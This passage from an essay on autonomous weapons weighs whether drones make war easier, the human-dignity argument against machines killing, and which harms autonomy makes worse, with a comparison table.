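Earlier remote weapons offer some evidence that a country uses force more readily when its own soldiers are safer. Between 2004 and 2018, the United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, a country with which it was not at war. It probably would not have sent in ground troops that many times. During the bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration told Congress that a law limiting undeclared hostilities to 60 days did not apply, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties.

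But losing a machine can also make it easier to back down. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if a pilot had died. And the risk of losing many soldiers does not reliably prevent wars. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with well over 100,000 troops.

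The claim that wars will last longer seems plausible. Kramer writes that drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine. Autonomous drones do not need pilots, so an army that is running out of people could keep attacking. For an invaded country, though, the alternative to a longer war may be defeat. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media presents battlefield AI as a matter of survival as well as ethics.

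Being able to use force without risking soldiers probably makes raids and small interventions more common, but its effect on large wars is unknown. Most of the evidence concerns weapons that people operated from a distance, so we can infer little from it about autonomy itself. A confirmation rule might restrain governments slightly, since every attack would take up an operator's time. A good recall system could make governments more willing to use the weapons by making them more dependable. Requiring a legislature's approval even when no soldiers are at risk would be a more direct way to keep governments from going to war too easily.

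### Killing the right person

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed along the top of a trench. Orwell did not fire, partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. The man was a lawful target. If a drone had recognised him as a soldier and killed him, there would have been no error to prevent, no defect to repair and no violation to compensate.

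Many opponents of autonomous weapons think something would be wrong even if the weapons targeted people accurately. Heyns (2017) distinguishes whether machines can do this, which is partly an engineering question, from whether they should have the power of life and death over people. Heyns argues that giving them this power may violate both the right to life and the right to dignity. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that even if these weapons protected life adequately, they could not respect human dignity, because they cannot appreciate the value of a life or what its loss means.

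*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* criticises campaigners for relying so heavily on the danger to civilians. Better technology might remove that danger. An argument based on it also implies that machines may kill any number of soldiers if they spare everyone else. The dignity argument has wide appeal. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites a global survey in which the most common reason for opposing autonomous weapons was that machines should not be allowed to kill. The dignity argument was still central in December 2026, when ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

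One objection is that war has never treated soldiers with much dignity. A gunner who shells a trench at night kills whoever is asleep there without considering any of them as individuals. Supporters of the dignity argument can reply that the gunner at least decided to kill the people in that trench. But a commander who sends a drone to attack soldiers in the same trench has made much the same decision. The two cases differ more as the drone searches for longer and over a wider area, until the commander has no idea who will die.

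A harder objection is that banning autonomous weapons for the sake of dignity could lead to more civilian deaths. If the weapons would kill ten civilians in a battle where soldiers would kill 15, five more civilians would die under the ban. Some people think that upholding a moral line justifies those deaths, but it is less clear that the five civilians would agree.

The dignity argument also creates a problem for human confirmation. If dignity requires someone to consider the victim seriously, an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has not met that requirement. If it requires only that a human made the decision, the decision to launch might be enough, and confirmation would add nothing. Confirmation helps only when the person has enough time and a clear enough view to do what Orwell did.

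This is a good reason to insist on a real human decision before a weapon attacks an individual person. It applies less clearly when the target is a missile or an empty vehicle. It also doesn't quite fit the Zaporizhzhia attack, where the drone was not looking for people and so did not judge the three victims.

### Which gaps are new?

Supporters of confirmation and recall can fairly answer that they never offered either as a cure for war. Cars still need good brakes, even though brakes do not stop a driver from deliberately running someone over. Supporters can add that people kill civilians in all of these ways without autonomous weapons. Kramer notes that Bubynets and the two men were among thousands of Ukrainian civilians who have died in Russian airstrikes.

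Some experts argue that future weapons should be required to have AI, because a shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. AI may help when a drone's owner wants it to turn away from civilians, but an army that is aiming at petrol stations may not want its drones to turn away.

| Harm | Already common when people do the fighting? | What autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders | Yes | Worse: fewer people are in a position to refuse |
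| Lawful civilian deaths | Yes | Uncertain: possibly fewer in each attack, but more attacks |
| Categories that are too broad | Yes, as in the free-fire zones of the Vietnam War | Worse: nobody on the spot notices the exceptions |
| Wrong targets from software that is not a weapon | Yes, with faulty human intelligence | Little, since a person orders the attack, though AI can propose far more targets |
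| Deaths that nobody examines | Yes | Worse without a data link; better if the weapon keeps records that outsiders can read |
| Enemies who ignore the rules | Yes | Somewhat worse, because the parts are cheap and easy to resell |
| Going to war too easily | Yes, with aircraft and piloted drones | Probably somewhat worse |
| Killing without considering the victim | Yes, with artillery and mines | Worse when the weapon selects individual people |

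The most serious change may be that fewer people are in a position to refuse. Human Rights Watch argues that most people have an innate resistance to killing, which a machine cannot share. The long history of massacres shows that this resistance is not very dependable. But a commander who wants to attack 40 petrol stations with piloted drones needs pilots, any of whom might object, miss on purpose or talk to a journalist. With autonomous drones, the same commander may need only a programmer and a few people to launch them.

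Records could make up for some of this. The code on the Zaporizhzhia module was a kind of written order indicating what the drone was meant to attack, and a court might find it more reliable than a pilot's memory. But it doesn't show what the drone's camera captured in the last few seconds. Investigators could read the code only because it wasn't encrypted, and the Russian army can easily encrypt it in future drones.
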